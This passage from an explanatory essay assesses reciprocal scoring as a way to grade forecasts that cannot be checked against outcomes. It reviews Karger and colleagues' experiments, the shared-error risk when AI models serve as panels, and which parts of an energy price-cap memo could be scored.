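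Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who predicted ten outcomes, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks in advance. The groups differed in how they could win $100. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| Group | How to win the prize | Error in central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
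|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Match a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Outcome scoring | Match what happens | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | Match what happens | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring on the main measure and slightly worse on the other (p = .03). It did clearly better than the control group on both. Rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts can therefore motivate them to forecast the world carefully.

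However, people in the experiment were trying to match a panel of superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict real outcomes. That competition tied the panel's forecasts directly to reality. Two teams predicting each other's views on ten years of investment would have no such tie. The experiment also covered only four weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether the method works for 25 years.

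A second study used the method on questions that can't resolve. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on recommendations that hold up in hindsight. This is good evidence that the method can produce a usable ranking during a crisis, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies that governments didn't adopt. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions, and that this is a bigger problem for policy effects than for questions that eventually resolve.

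Organizers also have to decide whose judgment to use as the target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their short-run records give little reason to prefer one group's long-run forecasts.

AI would make reciprocal scoring much cheaper, but shared mistakes would be a greater risk. Two copies of one model would probably agree most of the time because they learned from the same text. Models from different companies would be better, though they also learn from much of the same text. A panel of people could provide a more independent target, but using one would make training slow again.

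### The energy answer under the best available scores

These methods can give some kind of score to most of the energy answer, but the scores measure different things.

| Part of the answer | Best available score | What remains unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecast | The January inflation figure, or a market price until then | Whether inflation was worth predicting |
| Effect of the cap | Agreement with skilled forecasters about introducing the cap immediately | The true effect, and any mistake the forecasters share |
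| Long-run effect | Agreement with skilled forecasters now, and investment figures in ten years | The accuracy of the forecast until then, and the cap's share of any change |
| Weighing | None; outcomes can test only the facts used in the argument | How much relief now is worth how much debt later |
| Framing | Agreement with other experts about which options deserve attention | The value of an option that the other experts missed |

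Developers could start improving the scores for the cap's effect and its long-run consequences now. For the long-run consequences, they could add early signs from a conditional tree, such as whether energy companies cut their spending plans by March. For the cap's effect, they could test how well an adviser forecasts interventions in simulations, which would at least show whether it confuses a policy's effects with its causes.

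Graders could use a rubric to check whether the memo states who pays for the relief, but somebody would have to choose the criteria and their weights. With reciprocal scoring, panels could predict each other's verdicts on the trade-off. That would measure what the panels think, and a panel of charity workers might reach a different verdict from a panel of bondholders.

To score framing, Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that teams predict each other's judgments of which questions are worth asking and which policies are worth trying. This would reward an adviser for suggesting insulation if other experts were likely to think of it too, but otherwise the adviser would score better by leaving it out.
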